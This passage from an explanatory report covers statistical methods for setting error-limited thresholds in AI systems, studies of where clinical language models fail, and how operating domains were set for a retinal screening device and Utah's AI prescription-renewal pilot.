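*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalised the idea to other kinds of error and other settings. For each candidate threshold, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. It then chooses which thresholds to accept using a rule that corrects for testing more than one. The table shows the method applied to an invented set of 1,200 labelled cases, with an error limit of 5% and a confidence level of 95%.

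| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 31 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

All five observed rates are below 5%, but not all the thresholds are safe choices. With the Bonferroni correction, each threshold has to pass its test at the 1% level, so the lowest acceptable one is 0.90. *Fixed sequence testing* often does better. The operator decides on an order beforehand, here from strictest to loosest, tests each threshold at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Thresholds down to 0.80 pass, and 0.70 fails. The operator may not skip ahead to 0.60, even though it would have passed on its own.

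### Guarantees on average

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced, gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. It applies when a setting λ can make a system more cautious and the loss on any case never rises as λ increases. If the loss is at most B, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases and α is the limit. In effect, it adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. With 99 calibration cases, a limit of 10% and a loss of 1 for each error, it permits nine errors. A 95% guarantee for a single threshold chosen beforehand would permit only four.

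Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss below the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. In a test on images of gut polyps, the method aimed to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

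Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, showed how misleading this can be with little data. They studied conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set includes the right one. They used it to identify tissue types in colon images, with a target of including the right answer 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of calibrations produced sets that included the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this problem disappeared. They note that their criticism does not generally apply to methods such as Learn then Test, which give a confidence level for the particular calibration.

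Conformal risk control also doesn't work directly on the error rate among accepted answers, because that rate can rise as the threshold becomes stricter (see the earlier table of ten cases). An operator can instead limit the share of *all* cases that receive a wrong answer, which never rises as the system abstains more. But the error rate among the answers people see can be higher than this limit. If a system answers 20% of cases, a limit of 1% of all cases allows up to 5% of its answers to be wrong.

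All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and could just as well have been among them, an assumption we can't check with a formula.

### Thresholds for language models

These methods need only a score and a record of which answers were right, so they also work for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each score threshold and selects the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting the target.

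However, small shortcuts can invalidate a guarantee. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier method called LEC, which accepts as many answers as it can while keeping the number of errors plus one within the permitted share of those answers. At a limit of 10%, for example, it could accept 100 answers with nine errors. This resembles conformal risk control, but the error rate among accepted answers does not fall steadily with the threshold. Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which LEC exceeds its error limit even when all the data come from the same source.

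The repair starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe with some margin, and searches only a limited number of answers beyond it. Suppose the error limit is 10% and the starting threshold answers half of all questions with a 4% error rate. With 1,000 calibration questions, the formula lets the search cover 33 more answers, which adds at most about three percentage points of coverage. The repaired guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a similar approach, extending the guarantee to settings that change little when one calibration case changes.

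### No guarantee for every individual

A patient wants to know whether a prediction is reliable for someone like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for the fall in each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

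Earlier theorems, which Barber and colleagues review, show that no method can fix this completely without assumptions about the data. When features vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% for every individual must give ranges of infinite average length for almost everyone, because no earlier patient is exactly like the new one. Even if many similar patients did well, outcomes could change suddenly at the new patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms, and a guarantee without assumptions has to allow for that.

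Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal, a 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, at most 5% of its members would get wrong ranges. They proved that no method can do essentially better. The resulting ranges are usually too wide to be useful.

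Guarantees become practical when someone names the groups beforehand. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) achieves exact guarantees for any finite list of groups, even if they overlap. Each guarantee still covers only the average within a group, so a region with an error rate below 1% could contain a pocket, just under 1% of its cases, where the system always fails. To rule out such pockets, one must assume that similar cases have similar error rates. That assumption may be reasonable for blood pressure, but it is doubtful for a language model that fails when someone rewords a question.

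Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested thresholds for named groups of multiple-choice questions. When they changed the mix of groups moderately, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by features such as subject and difficulty, with a Bonferroni correction. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage (the share of questions answered) fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of these two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

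The correction covers the number of groups but not the 100 candidate thresholds the method tries in each, so the method's stated confidence may be too high. The experiment is still good evidence that a guarantee that holds on average can fail when the mix of cases changes.

### The zero-error horizon

Sampling leaves some doubt about untested cases. If a task has a finite number of possible inputs, a tester can remove that doubt by trying them all. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines the *zero-error horizon* as the largest size n such that a model solves every problem up to that size. To find it, a program tests all problems of size 1, then all of size 2, and so on until the model makes a mistake.

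For multiplication, Sato measured a problem's size by the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2 was right on all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. When it had to judge whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, its horizon was only four characters, because it got the five-character string 11000 wrong.

A random sample could easily miss such errors. If a model gets only one of the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 wrong, a test of 299 random products will miss that error 97% of the time. The horizon can also distinguish models with the same average accuracy. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, were both right on 98.6% of those products, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

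The result is exact only for the tested model, prompt and method of generating answers. Sato always took the model's most probable next token. Sato also repeated the multiplication test on Qwen2.5 models with five prompts, for example replacing "Compute" with "Evaluate".

| Parameters | Lowest horizon | Highest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21 | 22 |
| 14 billion | 26 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 33 | 46 |
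| 72 billion | 40 | 45 |

For safety-critical work, Sato recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest horizon. This is sensible, but the exact result then becomes an estimate, because an untested prompt could give a lower one. Text before the question, such as the earlier steps of a longer calculation, could also change the answer. Even the same prompt may give different results. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a testing method for business AI agents, notes that rounding and the way servers group requests can change a model's output even with random sampling turned off.

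Exhaustive testing soon requires a lot of computation. The number of multiplication problems grows with the square of the largest factor, and the number of binary strings doubles with each extra character. Sato made the search up to about ten times faster by sharing computation between similar problems, which allows somewhat larger problems to be tested but doesn't stop this growth. The horizon can also exclude many cases that a model handles well, because a single mistake on a small problem ends the search.

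### When a safety result expires

A safety result describes one version of a system on one population of cases. When either changes, the operator needs to know which evidence still applies.

A change in the mix of regions is the easiest to deal with, because the operator can recalculate the overall error rate from the regional rates. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester measures 94% accuracy and another 86% because they use different mixes of animals, but both can reweight their results to get 90.7% for Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that reweighting can also preserve a formal guarantee, provided that only the proportions of the groups have changed. Separate limits for each region are more robust still,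 because if every region's error rate is below 1%, the overall rate is below 1% for any mix.

Reweighting does not help when the cases *within* a region change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. An operator can watch for this by tracking the features of incoming cases, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But the features may look the same while the error rate rises, so someone also has to check a random sample of the system's answers.

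The zero-failure formula gives the number of cases to review in such a check. If the error rate has risen to 5%, reviewing 59 random cases gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If it has risen to 1%, the same chance requires 299 cases. But one error doesn't prove that the rate is above the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. To avoid suspending a good system, an operator needs a larger sample and a rule, fixed in advance, for how many errors to allow.

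If the error rate has changed, setting a new threshold requires new labelled cases. Salem and colleagues found that after a prompt change, recalibrating on data with the new prompt restored their limits.

After a model update, a system needs to be tested again, even if the cases are the same. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends turning every failure in use into a permanent test case and running each case several times, counting it as passed only if every run succeeds. It also compares the old and new versions on the same cases using McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version passes and the other fails. Suppose an update fixes 20 failures and introduces eight. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.6% of the time, so the new version is probably better overall. But if all eight new failures fall in one region that previously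 had none, that region may no longer be safe.

Old failures are useful for catching mistakes that return, but passing them doesn't establish an error rate, because they are not a random sample and the developers may have tuned the new version to them. To renew the claim that a region's error rate is below 1%, the operator again needs at least 299 fresh cases from it. (Medical devices have additional rules for updates.)

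A retest may also have too few trials to show whether a region is still safe. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting AI agents, allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent had to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower end of the confidence interval was 78.9%. An operator who gets this result after an update should run more trials before returning the region to the safe operating domain.

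## Where do clinical AI systems fail?

It takes about 300 cases to show that a clinical AI system errs less than 1% of the time in even one region, and many published studies have fewer. These smaller studies can still show which features of a patient or a question are associated with failure, especially when separate teams working on different diseases find the same association.

### Five patterns in neurology

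*Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies published between 2023 and early 2026 and described five recurring patterns of failure. The table lists one of the supporting studies for each pattern.

| Pattern | Example | Sample | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Risk of made-up references in answers for epilepsy patients | 378 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
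| Poor calibration | Detected all epilepsy, but cleared only 26.7% of people without it | 37 | GPT-4 |
| Bias towards treatment | Recommended a clot-dissolving drug against expert opinion in 11 cases | 105 | GPT-4 |
| Poor numerical reasoning | Forecasts of stroke severity unrelated to the outcome (r = 0.05) | 230 | GPT-4 |
| Gaps in knowledge | Less accurate at recognising strokes in the cerebellum | 46 | GPT-4 |

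The first three examples are error types. The last two come closer to failure regimes, but a doctor who already knows that a stroke is in the cerebellum doesn't need a model to locate it. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones in all five examples.

The epilepsy result is especially uncertain because it comes from only 37 cases. With so few, a figure of 26.7% means that GPT-4 cleared either four people out of 15 or eight out of 30. Another study in the same review, with a sample of 597 from emergency departments, found that ChatGPT-4.0 had the opposite problem, detecting only 17.6% of epilepsy cases. The model's tendency to overdiagnose may therefore depend on the setting or on how doctors write their notes.

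The review is a preprint with visible mistakes. Its flow diagram describes 21 studies on a different subject, and one table entry is an unfinished drafting note. Gorenshtein and colleagues also rated all 36 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of small, single-centre or artificial samples. The five patterns are useful suggestions of what to test, but the review can't show how common they are.

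### Rare and atypical cases

In one of the neurology studies, GPT-4 was tested on 29 case descriptions and was right on 93% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. In another, it located the source of epileptic seizures better than specialists overall, but it was weaker when the source was in a rarely affected part of the brain, such as the cingulate cortex. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reports that models also did poorly on rare subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue or bone.

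These studies are small or report few numbers, but their results match those of the much larger tests of rare facts described earlier, so rarity is one of the better-supported features.

A rule against using a model for rare diseases is hard to apply because when a patient arrives with symptoms, nobody knows yet whether the disease is rare. A hospital could exclude treatment questions about patients already diagnosed with sarcoma, but it couldn't tell doctors to avoid the model whenever a headache has an unusual cause.

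Letting a model search reference material should help with rare diseases. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that this raised accuracy at classifying brain tumours from 22% to 90%. However, the study had only 30 cases, its table entry is unfinished, and another table gives the starting accuracy as 0% rather than 22%.

### Missing, false and irrelevant details

The triage test of OpenEvidence (the tool for doctors) and the exam questions with essential facts removed already provide some evidence that missing information is a warning sign.

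False information can be worse. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted made-up clinical details in case descriptions to mislead models. The models produced false content in 50–82% of cases, and warnings in the prompt did not eliminate the problem. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary records, where false details are less common. Users would also struggle to recognise this regime, because they would correct any detail they knew was false.

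Details that should make no difference can also change an answer. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a test of 16 models with 1,000 questions. In 100 of the questions, only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity varied, and the models had to forecast mortality or healthcare costs. The models scored an average of 0.11 for keeping the same forecast across races, and none scored above 0.5.

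Men and women with the same illness can have different death rates, so a changed forecast isn't always worse. The result shows that the forecasts are unstable, but it doesn't identify which patients get inaccurate ones.

### Doses and drug advice

In the neurology review's main example of poor numerical reasoning, GPT-4 had to predict how severe a stroke would be on day seven. This task mainly tests prognosis, which is difficult even with perfect arithmetic. Combining GPT-4 with a statistical model trained on patient data raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.51, but that still explained only about a quarter of the variation. Studies of medication provide more direct evidence of poor numerical reasoning.

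Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested OpenEvidence on drug questions. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply to the question. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a group of health librarians, says the team combined a literature review with specific drug queries. This design can prove that such errors happen, but it can't show how often they happen or which kinds of dose the tool is most likely to get wrong.

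The miscarriage example suggests that a tool can cite real papers but apply them to the wrong patient. Checking that the references exist would miss this error. Made-up references were a well-known problem with ChatGPT-3.5. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

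OpenEvidence has changed since the Wisconsin team tested it. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports the release of new models in September and a score of 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The specific errors may therefore be gone, but someone would have to repeat the drug queries to find out, because an exam score doesn't settle that.

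Other teams have found dosing errors in other systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4's dosage recommendations were 84% accurate, and results varied by disease and organ system. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Doximity, a clinical AI company, found frequent dosing errors in popular general models. Doximity sells a competing dose-checking tool, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

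Drug questions are hard for doctors too. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared primary care physicians with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, on 600 medication questions. On the easier questions, with reference material available, AMIE got 73.8% right and the physicians 67.4%. Drug advice therefore seems to have a high error rate across several systems. But it is a very broad category, and these studies don't show whether the errors are concentrated in something narrower, such as doses that depend on kidney function.

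### Patients who don't fit the guideline

A guideline describes the best treatment for a typical patient, and a doctor may have good reasons to depart from it if the patient is frail or has other illnesses. Liu, Wang and He reviewed 29 publications related to AI in tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. They found that models often recommend the guideline's treatment and ignore reasons why a particular patient shouldn't have it.

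Their most detailed example is a study by Birsin and colleagues of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. ChatGPT-5 and the tumour board each chose between observation, a single type of chemotherapy drug and a stronger combination. They made the same choice for 70.4% of patients and agreed on whether to give any chemotherapy for 91.1%. These percentages imply that 37 of the 53 disagreements were only about which chemotherapy to give.

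When the two disagreed, ChatGPT-5 mostly recommended more treatment. Agreement was lower for patients who were 70 or over, too unwell to work, or had several risk factors. Doctors know these characteristics before they consult a model, so using them to limit its operating domain would be practical.

But Liu and colleagues stress that a model can disagree with a tumour board without being wrong. Boards make mistakes, and they sometimes overruled a model because of earlier side effects or patient wishes that were missing from the model's input. The remedy in those cases is to supply that information. The review also states that models tended to escalate treatment most in younger, healthier patients. If so, overtreatment may not explain the lower agreement for older patients.

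The bias towards doing more is the best-supported pattern here, because different teams have found it in different diseases and in models several generations apart. Models recommended more aggressive treatment than tumour boards for gynaecological cancers, and GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy too readily in borderline cases among 101 brain-tumour patients. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini ordered unnecessary investigations in 17–25% of 28 neurology test cases. ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence were also too cautious about minor problems.

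Doctors can expect a model to lean towards more treatment, but there are exceptions, such as the missed epilepsy in emergency departments and ChatGPT Health's advice about asthma. They therefore can't assume that a recommendation to wait is safe.

### Accuracy and high-risk errors in radiology

Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open language models on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the answer options that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if acted on. Choosing a wrong option with this mark counted as a high-risk error.

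Each model answered every question under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 answers. The last column of the table counts high-risk errors that a model repeated consistently when asked the same question several times.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's note supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
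| The same note with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from one search of Radiopaedia | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The two kinds of search gave the clearest example of accuracy improving while safety got worse. The multi-step search was more accurate than the single search, but it also led to more high-risk errors and more confident errors. A hospital that compared only accuracy would choose the multi-step search without noticing the increase in these errors.

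The difference in high-risk errors is small, however, at 1.4 questions out of 200. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of all errors in every condition, so they mostly rose and fell with the total. The increase in confident errors is larger and better supports the paper's title. Even so, compared with receiving the question alone, the multi-step search increased confident high-risk errors in 18 models and reduced them in 14.

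The clinician's notes helped most, but the radiologist wrote them knowing the right answer. The results with these notes therefore show how well models can use ideal evidence, which no hospital could supply for a question it hasn't yet answered. Wind and colleagues attribute 43% of the variation in accuracy to the test condition and only 9% to the model family. The two conditions with notes probably account for most of that 43%, because accuracy differs by less than five percentage points among the other four.

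Judging harm is also difficult. A second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels and tended to apply the label more widely. The comparisons between conditions use one consistent set of labels, but another radiologist's labels could give quite different absolute rates.

High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. When models received only the question, about 46% of all high-risk errors came from the 15 worst questions, which made up 7.5% of the test. On the worst one, 33 of the 34 models chose a harmful answer.

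These 15 questions do not yet amount to a failure regime. They all asked for a diagnosis, but so did most of the test, and they covered the chest, abdomen, brain and other parts of the body. Nobody has identified a feature that would predict which other questions belong with them. At least two of the 15 were answered incorrectly by every model, so doctors should also check the answer key.

### Three models with the same wrong answer

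A hospital that asks several models and takes the majority answer would still miss some such errors, because models sometimes choose the same wrong answer. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models and found that all three chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions without a search and 6.5% with a single search. If three models were each wrong on 15% of questions and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only about 0.3%.

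The problem is clearest in the group with the largest models (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1). With a single search, its majority answer was right on 87% of the 200 questions and wrong on 26. On 18 of those 26, all three models gave the same wrong answer. A unanimous answer from this group was therefore wrong at least 9% of the time, so a doctor shouldn't treat agreement as confirmation.

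Searching raised this group's accuracy from 85.5% to 87.0% but also raised its rate of shared errors from 7% to 9%. Shared errors may have increased because all three models read the same retrieved passages. Across all the tests, the groups did slightly worse on average than their best member.

Asking the same model repeatedly also helped little. Eight models answered each question up to 20 times. When they had only the question, taking each model's most common answer raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. The models probably repeated most of their errors across attempts, as they did on the trap question described earlier.

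Shared errors also appeared in the genetics benchmark described earlier. The exact rates from the radiology test may not apply to other systems, because it used only open models and included no images.

### New hospitals and populations

A model can also fail on ordinary patients because it is being used in a new place. The best-known case, which predates today's language models, is a model from the electronic health records supplier Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

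In a 2021 evaluation, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at the alert threshold examined, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current product, but they show how much worse a model can perform in a hospital than in its developer's tests.

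Few studies of language models check for this. In the neurology review, 94% had no external validation. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the answers matched management guidelines better when the search came from the United States. The clinicians knew where each search came from when they rated the answers, so this is only weak evidence that location matters. A hospital outside the United States still has reason to check answers against its national guidelines.

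### Well-defined tasks

Clinical AI does best when the task is narrow and the possible answers are few. In the neurology review, GPT-3 read scan reports and clinical notes for 100 stroke patients and judged who was suitable for mechanical clot removal. It correctly excluded 48 of the 50 unsuitable patients and identified 40 of the 50 suitable ones. Models also did well at extracting facts from notes, with F1 scores of about 0.9. One identified reasons not to give clot-dissolving drugs, although it sometimes mistook a past condition for a current one.

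Chatbots also do well on fixed questions about well-documented drugs. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Copilot and Gemini on four questions about each of 20 oral cancer drugs. Average accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. Unlike the riskier questions in the Wisconsin study, these were not about what to do for a patient.

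Gorenshtein and colleagues contrast AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.94 on yes-or-no diagnoses with an accuracy of 42–54% on open-ended ones. The two measures aren't comparable, and a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options. But the colon cancer study also found better results with fewer options, using kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa rose from 0.54 with three treatment options to 0.72 with two.

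Specialised models may also do better than general ones on narrow tasks. GPT-4 with image input was 85% accurate at detecting changes on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 94% for models built for that purpose.

Most of these samples are too small to certify a safe operating domain. Two mistakes among the 50 unsuitable stroke patients give an error rate of 4%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 12%. The ten missed patients would have lost the chance of effective treatment if nobody had reviewed the model's answers.

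## How is a clinical system's operating domain set before use?

A few clinical AI systems have both a written operating domain and a trial large enough to measure errors inside it. The best-known is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, blood vessel damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised it to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images, the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine.

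### Who may be screened for diabetic retinopathy

Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* limits the system to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics must not use it for people who are pregnant, have had retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections, have certain other retinal diseases, or react badly to light. The retinal photographs must come from a Topcon NW400 camera.

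Clinics must also exclude anyone with blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct. Someone with new floaters could have any of several conditions. For a person with diabetes and no symptoms, the system only has to determine whether they have more than mild retinopathy.

Staff can check all these conditions before they take a photograph. Image quality is different, so the system checks it during the examination:

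1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the centre of vision.
2. An algorithm checks the area shown, the focus, the colour balance and the exposure.
3. If the photographs fail, the operator tries again, up to a limit of three attempts.
4. If they still fail, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more attempts.
5. If no set is good enough, the system gives no diagnosis.

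Digital Diagnostics tells clinics to send a patient to an eye specialist if the system gives no result even after eye drops, because the cause may be a cataract or severe retinopathy.

### The pivotal trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. The system's manufacturer paid for the study. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scans of retinal thickness. Three specialist readers graded the photographs without seeing the system's results. The table covers the 852 people with a complete expert grading.

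| System's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images too poor | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 208 | 644 |

The system gave a diagnosis for 96.1% of these people. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 87.2%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it cleared, was 90.7%. (These figures come from a statistical model, which for specificity also corrects for the deliberate recruitment of people with high blood sugar.)

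The estimated sensitivity exceeds the 85% target, as the paper says, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. The trial therefore shows that the system misses fewer than about 18% of cases, but doesn't show that it misses fewer than 15%. The misses were mostly less severe cases. When the experts also used the thickness scans, they found 51 people with sight-threatening disease, and the system had flagged 47 of them.

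An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff and partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts in the trial had better images than the system did. Using the laboratory figure to set the operating domain would have overestimated the system's sensitivity under trial conditions.

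A clinic also needs to know how many of the patients it reassures are ill. If a share π of patients have the disease, then

P(disease | cleared) = (1 − sensitivity) · π / [(1 − sensitivity) · π + specificity · (1 − π)].

In the trial, 25 of the 581 people cleared (4.3%) had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be 1.5% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease and 8.6% in one where 40% do. Two clinics that follow the same written conditions could therefore have very different error rates among the patients they send home.

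Coverage was also uneven. About 29% of participants with cloudy or ungradable lenses had no analysable result, because the system's result or the expert grading was missing, compared with 5% of the others. The figure was 13% for Black participants and 6% for white participants, although the paper reports no significant difference by race.

Finally, a negative result applies only to retinopathy. The system did not flag six of the eleven people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The maker therefore instructs clinics to arrange separate glaucoma screening.

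### Prescription renewals in Utah

The retinal system answers one question from one kind of image. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing how far a written list can limit Doctronic's AI system, which talks to patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs under a 12-month agreement with the state. The drugs treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

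Doctronic's AI system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company also excluded all injectable drugs. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars services outside the company's proposal, which only the office's director can amend, in writing. It also requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the system.

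Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients, then 10% of cases in a second phase and a random sample in a third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, converted below to figures per 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
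| Renew | Only the second reviewer agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Referral overly cautious | 87 |

Reviewers found about 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate, but this figure is probably too high. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

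The first phase is also too small to test the list. It has 250 patients for 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Even if none of the 250 was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%.

A drug list also leaves out the patient's current condition. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Two requests for the same permitted drug can therefore carry very different risks. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The record could supply past kidney tests or diagnoses, but not the patient's blood pressure that day.

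The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each such agreement is a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state has since extended the approach to new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reported in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic.

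### Landing an aircraft and diagnosing a patient

Aviation has long had such limits. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) describe automatic landing systems that pilots may not use when crosswinds or other environmental conditions are outside set limits. They consider it an open question whether engineers can build generative AI that stays within such clear boundaries.

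In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) explains why an operating domain is harder to set for general-purpose clinical AI. Engineers can specify the inputs to an aircraft landing, such as wind, runway and aircraft type, and can agree on what counts as success. But in an open diagnostic encounter, the clinical problem takes shape as the doctor asks questions, examines the patient and orders tests.

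One of Greengrass's invented cases shows the difficulty. A 58-year-old comes to an emergency department with chest pain after a long flight. The doctor considers a blood clot in the lung, but the chest wall is tender, which suggests a muscular cause. A scan rules out a clot and the patient goes home. The patient returns 38 hours later feeling worse, and a new examination finds pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart.

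As with rare diseases, a rule based on the diagnosis would have been useless on the first night. A rule based on the complaint, chest pain, would have been easy to apply but would cover many diseases with different error rates. Some of the most informative features were also unavailable until a doctor decided to look for them. A hospital could safely use the complaint to exclude all chest pain, but certifying the system for all chest pain would require evidence on each dangerous cause.

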